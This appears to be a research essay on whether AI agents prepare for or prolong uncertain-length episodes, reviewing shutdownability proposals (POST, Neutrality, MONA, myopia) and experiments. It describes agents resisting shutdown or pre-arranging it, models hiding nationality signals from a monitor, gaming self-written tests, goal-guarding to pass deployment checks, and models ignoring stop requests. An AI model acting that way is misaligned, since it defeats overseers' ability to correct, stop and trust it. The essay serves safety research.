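### Preferences only between episodes of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory here is one possible course of an episode, covering everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length episodes, but none between episodes of different lengths.

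Thornley defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers an option if it would always choose that option, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. A POST agent that wants points always chooses 1,000 steps with 100 points over 1,000 steps with 10. But it chooses at random between ten steps with 10 points and 1,000 steps with 100, even if the 100 points become a million. No single scale of value fits these choices, because the ten-step episode would have to be worth the same as both longer ones, which the agent values differently. This is deliberate, because an agent that ranks every episode on one scale will nearly always prefer some lengths to others, which gives it a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

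Outside training, an agent's choices rarely guarantee a particular episode length. Thornley argues that a competent agent gives every length at least a tiny probability, whatever it does. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could change its mind, and it would bet everything it had that the length wouldn't occur, even if it gained nothing by winning. Choosing whether to resist shutdown therefore means choosing between two gambles with the same possible lengths but different probabilities. POST alone doesn't determine how an agent chooses between such gambles, so Thornley needs further conditions.

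One is that the agent has preferences only between gambles with exactly the same possible lengths. Developers could train this directly. It also follows from POST if the agent meets three requirements:

- It never prefers one gamble to another unless it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.
- Its preferences never go round in a circle.
- If it has any preferences between gambles whose lengths only partly overlap, it prefers a gamble whenever it would almost certainly prefer the result and would never prefer the alternative's.

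Another condition is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. Thornley imagines an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which flavor you get for free. If you have no preference between the flavors, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

Together these conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality. Between two gambles with the same possible lengths, the agent chooses the one that is at least as good at every length and better at one or more. It therefore never gives up reward merely to change how likely each length is. The earlier agent that received 5 points at every step had a strong reason to lengthen its episode, because moving one percentage point of probability from ten steps to 10,000 was worth about 500 points. A neutral agent wouldn't give up a single point for this, because it would end up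 a point worse off whether the episode lasted ten steps or 10,000.

Resisting shutdown nearly always takes some time or computing power that the agent could spend on its goals, so Thornley concludes that a neutral agent will nearly always allow shutdown, even if training has gone wrong and its only goal is to make paperclips.

### Why a neutral agent still prepares

Neutrality doesn't settle Take or Invest, because Take is better in a ten-step episode and Invest is better in a 1,000-step one. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses X over Y if

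$$\sum_T u_T(X)>\sum_T u_T(Y)$$

Here u_T(X) is the expected utility of X if the episode lasts T steps. The sum covers every length the agent considers possible, provided there are finitely many. Unlike the expected value formula, this one doesn't contain the probabilities of the lengths.

To add up utilities from different episode lengths, the agent needs relative weights for them, which developers can set through training. Suppose one gamble gives an extra point only if the episode is short, another gives it only if the episode is long, and both lengths are equally likely. Training the agent to be indifferent between these gambles makes a point worth the same at either length.

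Take or Invest shows why the rule follows. Write (1, 100) for Invest, which earns 1 point in ten steps and 100 in 1,000, and (10, 10) for Take. By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest to an even gamble on (1, 90), which is no better at ten steps and worse at 1,000. At the exchange rate of one to one, it is indifferent between that gamble and an even gamble on (11, 80), since 10 points have only moved from one length to the other. By Neutrality again, it prefers (11, 80) to Take, which is worse at both lengths. If its preferences are transitive, it must prefer Invest to Take. The real odds of a long episode never entered the argument, because Neutrality compares gambles length by length even when their odds differ. (With more than two lengths, the proof also assumes that swapping part of a gamble for something equally good leaves the whole equally good.)

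A neutral agent that gives equal weight to 10 and 1,000 steps values Invest at 50.5 points and Take at 10, so it invests. An agent that maximizes expected value and gives the long episode a 2% chance values Invest at only 2.98 points, so it chooses Take. The neutral agent would still invest even if the long episode had a one-in-a-trillion chance. An agent designed to be neutral about length can therefore give more weight to an unlikely long episode than the agent it was meant to improve on.

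The weights don't have to be equal, however. Thornley points out that developers can set the exchange rate so that the agent acts as if it had any distribution of lengths they like. If utility is simply points multiplied by a weight for each length, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_T w_T\,V(a,T)$$

This is the expected-value formula with fixed weights w_T in place of probabilities. The agent chooses Take when the weight on 1,000 steps is 2%, and switches to Invest when that weight passes 9.1%, the same threshold as with probabilities.

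Because the weights are fixed, the agent also ignores new evidence about how long its episode will last. If the weight on 1,000 steps is 2%, the agent still chooses Take after an operator announces that a long episode is now 99% likely. With equal weights, it invests even when told that the task will almost certainly be short. And if many lengths are possible, developers have to choose something very like a prior over episode lengths. Equal weights on every length up to a million make Invest worth about 50,000 points, while weights that fall by 5% with each extra step make it worth 2. Neutrality+ removes most of the incentive to lengthen an episode, but the incentive to prepare for a long one still depends on the weights developers choose.

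### How a neutral agent can still go wrong

An agent that doesn't mind being shut down can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants money for its user can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step, which has a 99% chance after honest work and a 1% chance after theft. On average, working brings in $100 and stealing $3, but stealing brings in a dollar more at either episode length, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft, which they couldn't do with an agent that resisted.

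A neutral agent may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown in some cases. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the last step of a task is worth $3 or nothing, and the agent will probably be shut down before that step if it is worth $3. The agent could build a robot that prevents the shutdown only in the valuable case. The robot doesn't change the value of short episodes, which bring in $2 either way. But it makes a larger share of the long episodes valuable, which raises their average from $2.50 to $3.33. The neutral agent therefore builds the robot, although it wouldn't pay anything to resist shutdown after the coin has landed.

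Thornley calls this "managing the news" and expects it to be rare, because the agent would have to bind itself beforehand using very few resources. If the robot costs $1 and the weights are equal, the agent doesn't build it. A neutral agent also has no reason to spend resources on secrecy that only delays shutdown, so people would probably notice the attempt. These replies seem reasonable for robots but less so for software, because an agent might leave behind a short program using almost no resources.

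### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to satisfy POST with a reward that shrinks when they keep choosing the same length. An agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, it receives

$$r=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\times\frac{c}{m}$$

where c is its score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often it has already chosen this one, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer games, since the best play at any length earns the same basic reward. The other factor rewards variety. With two lengths and λ at 0.9, an agent that chose the long game in the first two rounds has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again, and by about 1.11 if it switches. Because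 it can't remember what it chose before, the best it can do is choose a length at random and then play that length as well as possible.

In the games, agents collected coins on grids of up to five by five squares and could press a button to delay shutdown. After 100 million steps of training, Cullen and colleagues tested the agents on 200 new grids. They measured neutrality on a scale where an agent scores 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, while those trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score roughly the same.

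The new agents also collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random helps keep agents from learning those grids too closely.

The paper first reported a large effect in a small language model. In 100 prompts where influencing a human overseer would raise the expected reward overall but lower it at each episode length, the model chose to influence the overseer 47% of the time, compared with 91% after ordinary training. In October 2026, the team announced that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of its language-model results, and replaced those results with tests on four larger models.

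In the new training prompts, a model chose when to be shut down and how good its work would be. The main test then measured whether it would accept lower-quality work to make a later shutdown more likely. In one prompt, a legal summary would score 3 if shutdown came early, which was 65% likely, and 9 if it came late. Writing a script would cut the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lower both scores by 2. That raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should refuse because its score would be lower whether shutdown came early or late. The table gives the share of answers in which the model accepted lower scores to make late shutdown more likely, both in the main test and in a further test where doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

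| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, neutral training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, neutral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

All four models moved in the predicted direction, although their training had included only choices between lengths known for certain. Greater randomness doesn't explain the change, since it could have pushed Qwen3-14B's answers towards 50% but not below. Still, in the main test every model chose to pay in about two thirds of its answers or more, so the training made the models less willing to pay for more time but didn't make them neutral. The tests also covered only whether models would lengthen an episode. None of the tests offered a choice like Take or Invest, so the results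 don't show whether a model trained this way prepares for long episodes.

POST is supposed to be a backstop in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals, but Cullen and colleagues raise the worry that instilling POST reliably might be just as hard. Thornley expects it to be easier, because developers can readily observe which length an agent chose and reward it accurately.

### The cost in performance

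Thorstad objects that agents trained this way give up too much. He compares them to a person who reasons that they will either go to jail for not paying their taxes or they won't, and that either way they will be better off having kept the money. This ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise makes the best of each possible length but ignores its ability to bring about a longer and better episode. In the grid where a button extends the game from two steps to five, it chooses between the lengths at random even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins, and there is no upper limit on how much it could lose this way.

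Thornley's paper discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether or not somebody smashes your windshield, you would rather not have paid, but you should pay because paying makes the damage less likely. Thornley replies that this reasoning works only because you prefer paying and keeping the windshield to saving the $10 and losing it. A POST agent has no such preference between a long episode and a short one, so by its own standards it makes no mistake.

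This defends the agent's consistency but not its usefulness, because the people who use it may well want the longer episode. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best it could have done at the length it chose. The total number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but to score well on that measure an agent would always have to choose the longer game.

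How much performance an agent loses depends partly on what counts as shutdown. Thornley suggests counting only a particular signal that tells the agent to shut itself down. Being run over by a car then wouldn't count, so a neutral robot would still have reason to wait for a gap in the traffic. The same definition would help with the AI assistant that loses its user when satisfaction runs out. If only the developers' signal counts, a neutral assistant has a reason to build up trust, which it wouldn't have if the user's departure counted as shutdown. But it may also have a reason to pressure a user who wants to leave.

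Thorstad argues more broadly that safety measures with serious drawbacks are justified only by a comparably serious danger. If Thorstad's doubts about catastrophic shutdown resistance are right, neutrality may be worth its drawbacks only for systems that could do great damage.

### Counting a fixed number of steps

A simpler design is the myopic agent, which counts only the reward it receives within a fixed window of steps. A 50-step window keeps the agent from choosing Invest, but the agent still tries to survive until the end of the window. If it receives 5 points per step and expects to be shut down after ten steps, it would give up almost 200 points if necessary to keep running for the other 40. The window also moves forward with the agent, so at each step the agent has a reason to survive one step longer than before.

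An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how the size of the window can matter. An agent on a grid earns 1 point each time it pushes a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points on each step when it doesn't. A camera watching the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. There are two boxes, so the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first as well. This works because blocking the camera makes the episode longer.

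An agent that optimized only its next step, with an overseer's guidance about which moves were useful, pushed in one box as intended. As the researchers lengthened the agent's window, the number of steps it optimized, it became more likely to block the camera. But when they made the guidance less accurate, an agent with a very short window often failed at the task altogether and needed a longer one to do well. A window that is safe for one task may therefore be too short for another, and developers may not know beforehand which windows are both safe and long enough.

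### Approval in place of later rewards

The overseer's guidance is central to MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training with MONA gives the agent no incentive to prepare for a long episode or to bring one about, unless the overseer approves of doing so. In Take or Invest, the agent's choice therefore depends on how long the overseer expects the episode to last. If the overseer thinks there is a 2% chance that it will last 10,000 steps and scores actions by expected value, Invest will get the higher score and the agent will learn to invest. The argument about long episodes still applies under MONA, but the overseer decides whether to accept its conclusion.

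Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and the number of tests the program passed determined the model's reward for the second step. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then programs that did little more than pass them. Under MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on tests it hadn't seen.

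In the other task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

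These results depend on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model would make from the summary, the hidden signals returned, because a slanted summary still led to a better result. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good, without rewarding it for how things turn out. This can keep an agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't recognize. During its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved it.

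MONA also doesn't determine what the agent wants, and Farquhar and colleagues note that other goals could come from, for example, a character instilled by developers. A model that already cared about its whole deployment could still choose Invest, at least until an overseer's scores trained it not to. It would also have an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving a bad action, because that takes only one step.

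### Planning for the most probable world

An agent can also keep its usual goals but plan for only one possibility. *Open Problems with Myopia* mentions a proposal by Cohen and colleagues for an agent that plans using only the most probable model of the world. If each model in Take or Invest has a single episode length, the agent ignores a 2% chance of 10,000 steps and chooses Take.

It also ignores a 49% chance of a long episode, although Invest would then be worth about 490 points on average. At 51% it acts as if the long episode were certain, whatever the stakes. For example, given a 51% chance that the episode lasts 101 steps, the agent accepts a 49% chance of losing 9 points in order to gain a tenth of a point. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly objects that planning with one model helps an agent that thinks it might be in a simulation, but not one that thinks it probably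 is.

The result also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose it gives a 40% chance to exactly 10,000 steps and a 60% chance to a short episode, spread evenly over the ten lengths from 6 to 15. Each short length then has only a 6% chance, so the agent plans for 10,000 steps even though a short episode is more likely. A single model may also be probabilistic. If the most probable model is a timer that runs for 10,000 steps 2% of the time, the agent faces the same calculation as before and chooses Invest. The rule also doesn't prevent the agent from lengthening the episode, since the most probable model may allow it to avoid shutdown.

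*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) discusses a more drastic idea, which is to build agents that never reason about who they are or where they are in time. Such an agent would always think it knew its place, and it would refuse to cooperate with copies of itself at other times. This would stop it from sparing the button on the chance that it is past step 1,000. But it wouldn't help in Take or Invest, where the agent already knows it is at the first step and is unsure only how many steps will follow.

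False certainty about position could make an agent more far-sighted. In a 1,000-step episode, an agent that has lost count of its steps values Invest at about 50 points, but one that always assumes it has just started values it at 100. Developers would therefore have to control which belief the agent holds as well as how firmly it holds it. A commenter on the essay doubts that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and suspects that this would be about as hard as giving it the right goals.

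## What is known about trained systems

Whether a trained model acts on the small chance of a long episode depends largely on what its training rewarded. Suppose every training episode of Take or Invest ends after ten steps, so investing earns 1 point and taking earns 10. Many training methods compare each episode's reward with the average of a batch. If the model invests in half of the episodes, the average is 5.5, so Take scores 4.5 points above it and Invest 4.5 below. After enough updates, the model will almost always choose Take.

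### Where the training pressure weakens

This pressure is much weaker if preparing barely lowers the score. Saving a password in a file, for example, might lower it by 0.01 points instead of 9. If luck typically moves the score by about 3 points from one episode to the next, a 9-point loss is obvious almost immediately, but a 0.01-point loss would show up reliably only after about 720,000 episodes with the password saved and another 720,000 without. Training might therefore fail to remove the habit, or even strengthen it by chance.

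Training also can't penalize a choice the model never makes during training. A model that invested only when a task looked like the start of a project lasting months would earn the same reward in short training episodes as one that never invested.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a related result about shutdown. They consider an agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. Suppose its rewards make shutdown the best option there. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting makes staying on better, because the agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly. Both sets of rewards are equally consistent with training, which included neither state. Krakovna and Kramár construct situations in which the agent does better by avoiding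 shutdown under most of the rewards compatible with training. As Thorstad explains, their conclusion that the agent will probably avoid shutdown assumes that it is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that produce the best behavior in training. That is a strong assumption, because a neural network may learn some goals much more easily than others. For example, a model trained on short tasks might learn to finish quickly.

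Models seem to pick up general habits from the length of their training examples. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of an agent that works by typing commands into a computer. On a text-editing task, the version with a training horizon of 8K succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 turns on average. The version with twice that horizon succeeded in three of eight and took about 23. On another short task, the longer-horizon version often wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem and then broke the program while trying to fix it. The same persistence helped it on tasks where it had to recover from mistakes. This persistence looks more like a habit than a calculation, and a model could have such a habit without estimating how long its episode will last.

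Selection between models can also favor investments that ordinary training discourages. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave agents a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward but raises the next one. They set the discount factor to 0, so the agents should have learned to care only about the current reward. But when they trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the agents could learn to cooperate. Those that cooperated earned more between replacements, so they were more likely to be copied. Q-learning, a standard training method, sometimes produced cooperation even without replacement.

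Developers who choose between models by a month's results might apply a similar pressure, even if each training episode lasts only minutes. Krueger and colleagues removed the effect in their simplest tests by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own investment, but the method didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation.

### Which rewards a model will care about

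A model that learns to seek reward may not care about the period that the argument requires. Woodruff and Mallen think it will probably care only about its current episode, because training discourages caring about other episodes whenever one episode can affect another. If several copies of a model work on the same program and training scores each copy on its own part, a copy that stops to help another loses reward. A copy that uses steps to leave clues for later episodes also loses reward, and a monitor may catch it. Training may need to make only a small change, since wanting reward for every copy is so similar to wanting it for the current episode.

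A model could resist this change by earning reward now so that training leaves its motives alone, which Woodruff and Mallen call goal-guarding. They doubt that models will be very good at this in the near future, but models may not need to be, because episodes rarely affect one another in current training. Developers' tests could also favor goal-guarding models, which behave well in order to be deployed, while a model that cares only about its current episode has no such reason to hide its faults. Motives could shift during deployment too, for example through notes that copies of a model leave for each other.

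For models deployed in the near future, Woodruff and Mallen tentatively give a 55% probability to reward-seekers that care only about the current episode. They give 25% to those that care about later episodes and guard their goals, and 20% to those that care about later episodes but don't guard their goals. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, and they cover only these three types, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to seek reward at all.

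Uncertainty about episode length matters most for reward-seekers, the type assigned 55%, because they care only about the current episode. A model of either other type may prepare for the distant future even if it is certain that its current episode is short. Even so, a reward-seeker might know how long its episode will last, ignore unlikely lengths or, if Mallen's conjecture about clipping is right, place little extra value on very large rewards. The probability that a model is a reward-seeker and would let an unlikely long episode decide its action could therefore be well below 55%.

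### Beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on what they believe their grader rewards. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the compact style. If the first copy used it 93% of the time and the second 7%, for example, the gap would be 86 points in the grader's favor. Because the documents gave the grader and leadership opposite preferences, the researchers could rule out the explanation that the documents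 had merely brought the compact style to mind.

In versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability, the grader's advantage tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Whether it broke the promise depended much more on its beliefs about the grader in the late version than in the early one. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

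These results are good evidence that training can make a model follow its grader against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether the model pursues reward as an end or as a means to something else. The experiment also didn't vary the length of the episode or the probability that the grader would reward anything. A model with a gap of 86 points might be pursuing only its next reward, or it might be planning for an episode to which it assigns an extremely low probability.

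### Deadlines and long projects

Several studies test how models respond when they know how much time they have. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, such as $100,000, in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the smaller sum 95–100% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared.

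Rios-Sialer and colleagues also measured discounting in language models and found that those models discounted future money three to eight times less steeply than people do. Steep discounting would limit how much the possibility of a long episode affects an agent's choices, so this finding suggests that this protection is weaker. But the models' preferences weren't stable across contexts. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports that most models' choices between sooner and later payments didn't fit any orderly pattern of discounting.

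*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested planning over a much longer task, in which a model runs a simulated software company for 500 days. Research and advertising cost money immediately and may bring in revenue weeks later, so the model repeatedly faces choices like Take or Invest. Of the 16 models tested, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best run with more than the $1 million they started with. A program that followed fixed rules ended with $15.8 million, more than any of the models.

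When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the models, every model they tested finished with less money than it started with. The models may have kept investing in projects that would pay off too late, or they may have managed the company badly. Comparing how much each model spent on research in the first few weeks of the long and short simulations would help distinguish these explanations. It wouldn't show how the models respond to uncertainty about length, because they knew when the simulation would end.

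A model may also choose Take because it hasn't looked ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that language models that reason one step at a time tend to make greedy choices that neglect delayed consequences. With a method that made it examine possible futures before acting, a small Llama model often outperformed the much larger GPT-4o. Any test of how models respond to uncertain episode lengths therefore has to include a check that they can plan for known ones.

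### Reasons for not stopping

An agent that wants a longer episode might refuse to stop when its operator asks. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to respond. In all 63,000 tests, the models could check whether a request really came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work, and 1.4% of those based on recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest rate for any one model in these settings was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench.

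The researchers used another model to sort the reasons models gave for not stopping. Across the three settings, 12–26% of these responses put the task first, 5–14% described it as nearly finished, and 8–39% called the request suspicious. Many gave no reason. None of the main categories was a wish for a longer episode. Some models treated the request as a sign that little time remained. When told it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

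The timing of the refusals doesn't settle whether they come from reward-seeking either. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. A reward-seeking model could produce this pattern if it expected a single reward for finishing its task, because it would have most reason to resist when little work remained. The pattern would be harder to explain if the model earned reward at every step, since it would then have most to lose from an early shutdown.

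Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons a model states don't establish its motive. They also tested only goals given in the model's instructions, and gave it no way to stop the request from being sent. Like the tests of agents trained for neutrality, these tests concern lengthening an episode, so they provide little evidence about preparing for a long one.

### Games that may end after any round

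Repeated games come closer to testing uncertainty about length. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses a version in which both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the other gets 5. Against an opponent who stops cooperating for good once the player does, a player who stops gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in every later one. Cooperating is better if the player expects more than one further round, which is true when the chance of ending after each round is below 50%.

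Payne and Alloui-Cros told models this chance and had them play against each other and against various simple programs. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini changed its behavior in the direction the calculation predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation was least likely to benefit it. The models' explanations often mentioned how long the game might last. But the researchers ran each tournament only once and let successful strategies multiply. At 75%, Gemini soon played mainly against copies of itself and a program that began by defecting, so its 2% cooperation rate partly reflects its opponents.

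In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used six language models from 2024 and early 2025 to repeat a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. Some games ended at random and others after a fixed number of rounds that the players knew, but the researchers matched their expected lengths. The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative.

| Expected rounds | People, random ending | People, fixed ending | Models, random ending | Models, fixed ending |
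|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% | 33.3% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 10.1% | 38.4% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 21.4% | 37.8% | 24.0% |

When the expected length of the random games rose from two rounds to four, people cooperated more but the models didn't. Wording seems to have strongly affected the models. Both games in the first row last exactly one round, but the models cooperated about twice as often when the prompt described a 0% chance of continuing as when it simply said there would be one round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time with the first wording and only 37.5% of the time with the second.

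People cooperated more under random endings than fixed ones, even when the expected length was the same. Stakes-weighting could explain this, but so could the lack of a known last round. In the last round of a fixed game, a player loses nothing later by defecting, and players who foresee this have less reason to cooperate in earlier rounds. Very long random games are also rare. Even with a 75% chance of continuing after each round, only about 0.3% of games last more than 20 rounds. The results therefore don't show how people or models respond to a small chance of a very long game.

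Other studies give mixed results. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), most models cooperated more when the researchers raised the stated discount factor from 0.1 to 0.5 or 0.99, and reasoning models responded most clearly. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that a lower chance of continuing was associated with more effective cooperation in games where players could see one another's reputations. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that didn't know how long their game would last still cooperated about 90% of the time in its final rounds, but every game lasted 15 rounds, so the results don't show how models would respond to different probabilities. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) guarantees 200 rounds before a random ending with a 75% chance of continuing, which adds only three rounds on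 average.

### A test of stakes-weighting

No published study appears to isolate stakes-weighting over episode length. A suitable experiment would give a model a permanent choice with no opponent, and first vary the tail of the episode-length distribution while keeping the expected length fixed. In the table, every kind of episode has an expected length of 200 steps. Take is always worth 10 points. The delayed investment, as before, yields nothing until step 501 and then 0.1 point per step.

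| Possible lengths | Expected value of Invest | Expected value of delayed investment |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 200 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5% chance of ending after each step | 20 | 1.6 |
| 98% chance of ten steps, 2% chance of 9,510 | 20 | 18 |

An agent that maximizes expected value would always prefer Invest to Take, but would prefer the delayed investment only when the episode had a 2% chance of lasting 9,510 steps. An agent that planned for the expected length would never choose the delayed investment. In the last row, an agent that planned only for the most likely length would choose Take over either investment.

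Next, the researchers would keep the probability of a long episode at 2% and raise the stakes by making that episode longer. An agent that maximizes expected value switches from Take to Invest when the long episode reaches about 4,500 steps. An agent whose utility is the square root of its points switches at about 119,000, and one that squares probabilities switches at about 225,000. An agent that ignores probabilities below 5%, or gives no value to points beyond the first 100, never switches. The researchers could use the length at which a model switched to help identify which rule best describes its choices.

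Multiplying every payoff by the same amount wouldn't work as a test of this kind. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) does this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to see whether models respond to larger incentives, but in Take or Invest it would multiply the loss and the gain equally, so the threshold would stay the same. A better control would add 5 points per step whatever the model chose, which leaves the stakes unchanged. A model that then switched to Invest would be responding to the size of the total rather than to the stakes.

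The researchers would also need to check that the model chooses correctly when it knows the length, and to use the same wording for certain and uncertain lengths. Even then, if the model chose Invest after being told to maximize points, that might show only that it can do the arithmetic. To learn more about what the model itself pursues, they could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would train one copy of the model on documents saying that its graded episodes always last ten steps, and another on documents saying that 2% of them last 10,000 steps. Both copies would then do ordinary work in which they could make some sacrifice to prepare for a longer task.

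A final version could test whether training produces this kind of reasoning. Researchers could train a model on episodes of either ten or 1,000 steps, telling it the chance of the longer length before each one. The model would earn the most by investing whenever that chance was above 9.1%. Researchers could then give it an episode with a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 steps, a length not used in training. A model that had learned only the 9.1% cutoff would choose Take, while one that had learned to weigh probabilities by stakes would choose Invest.
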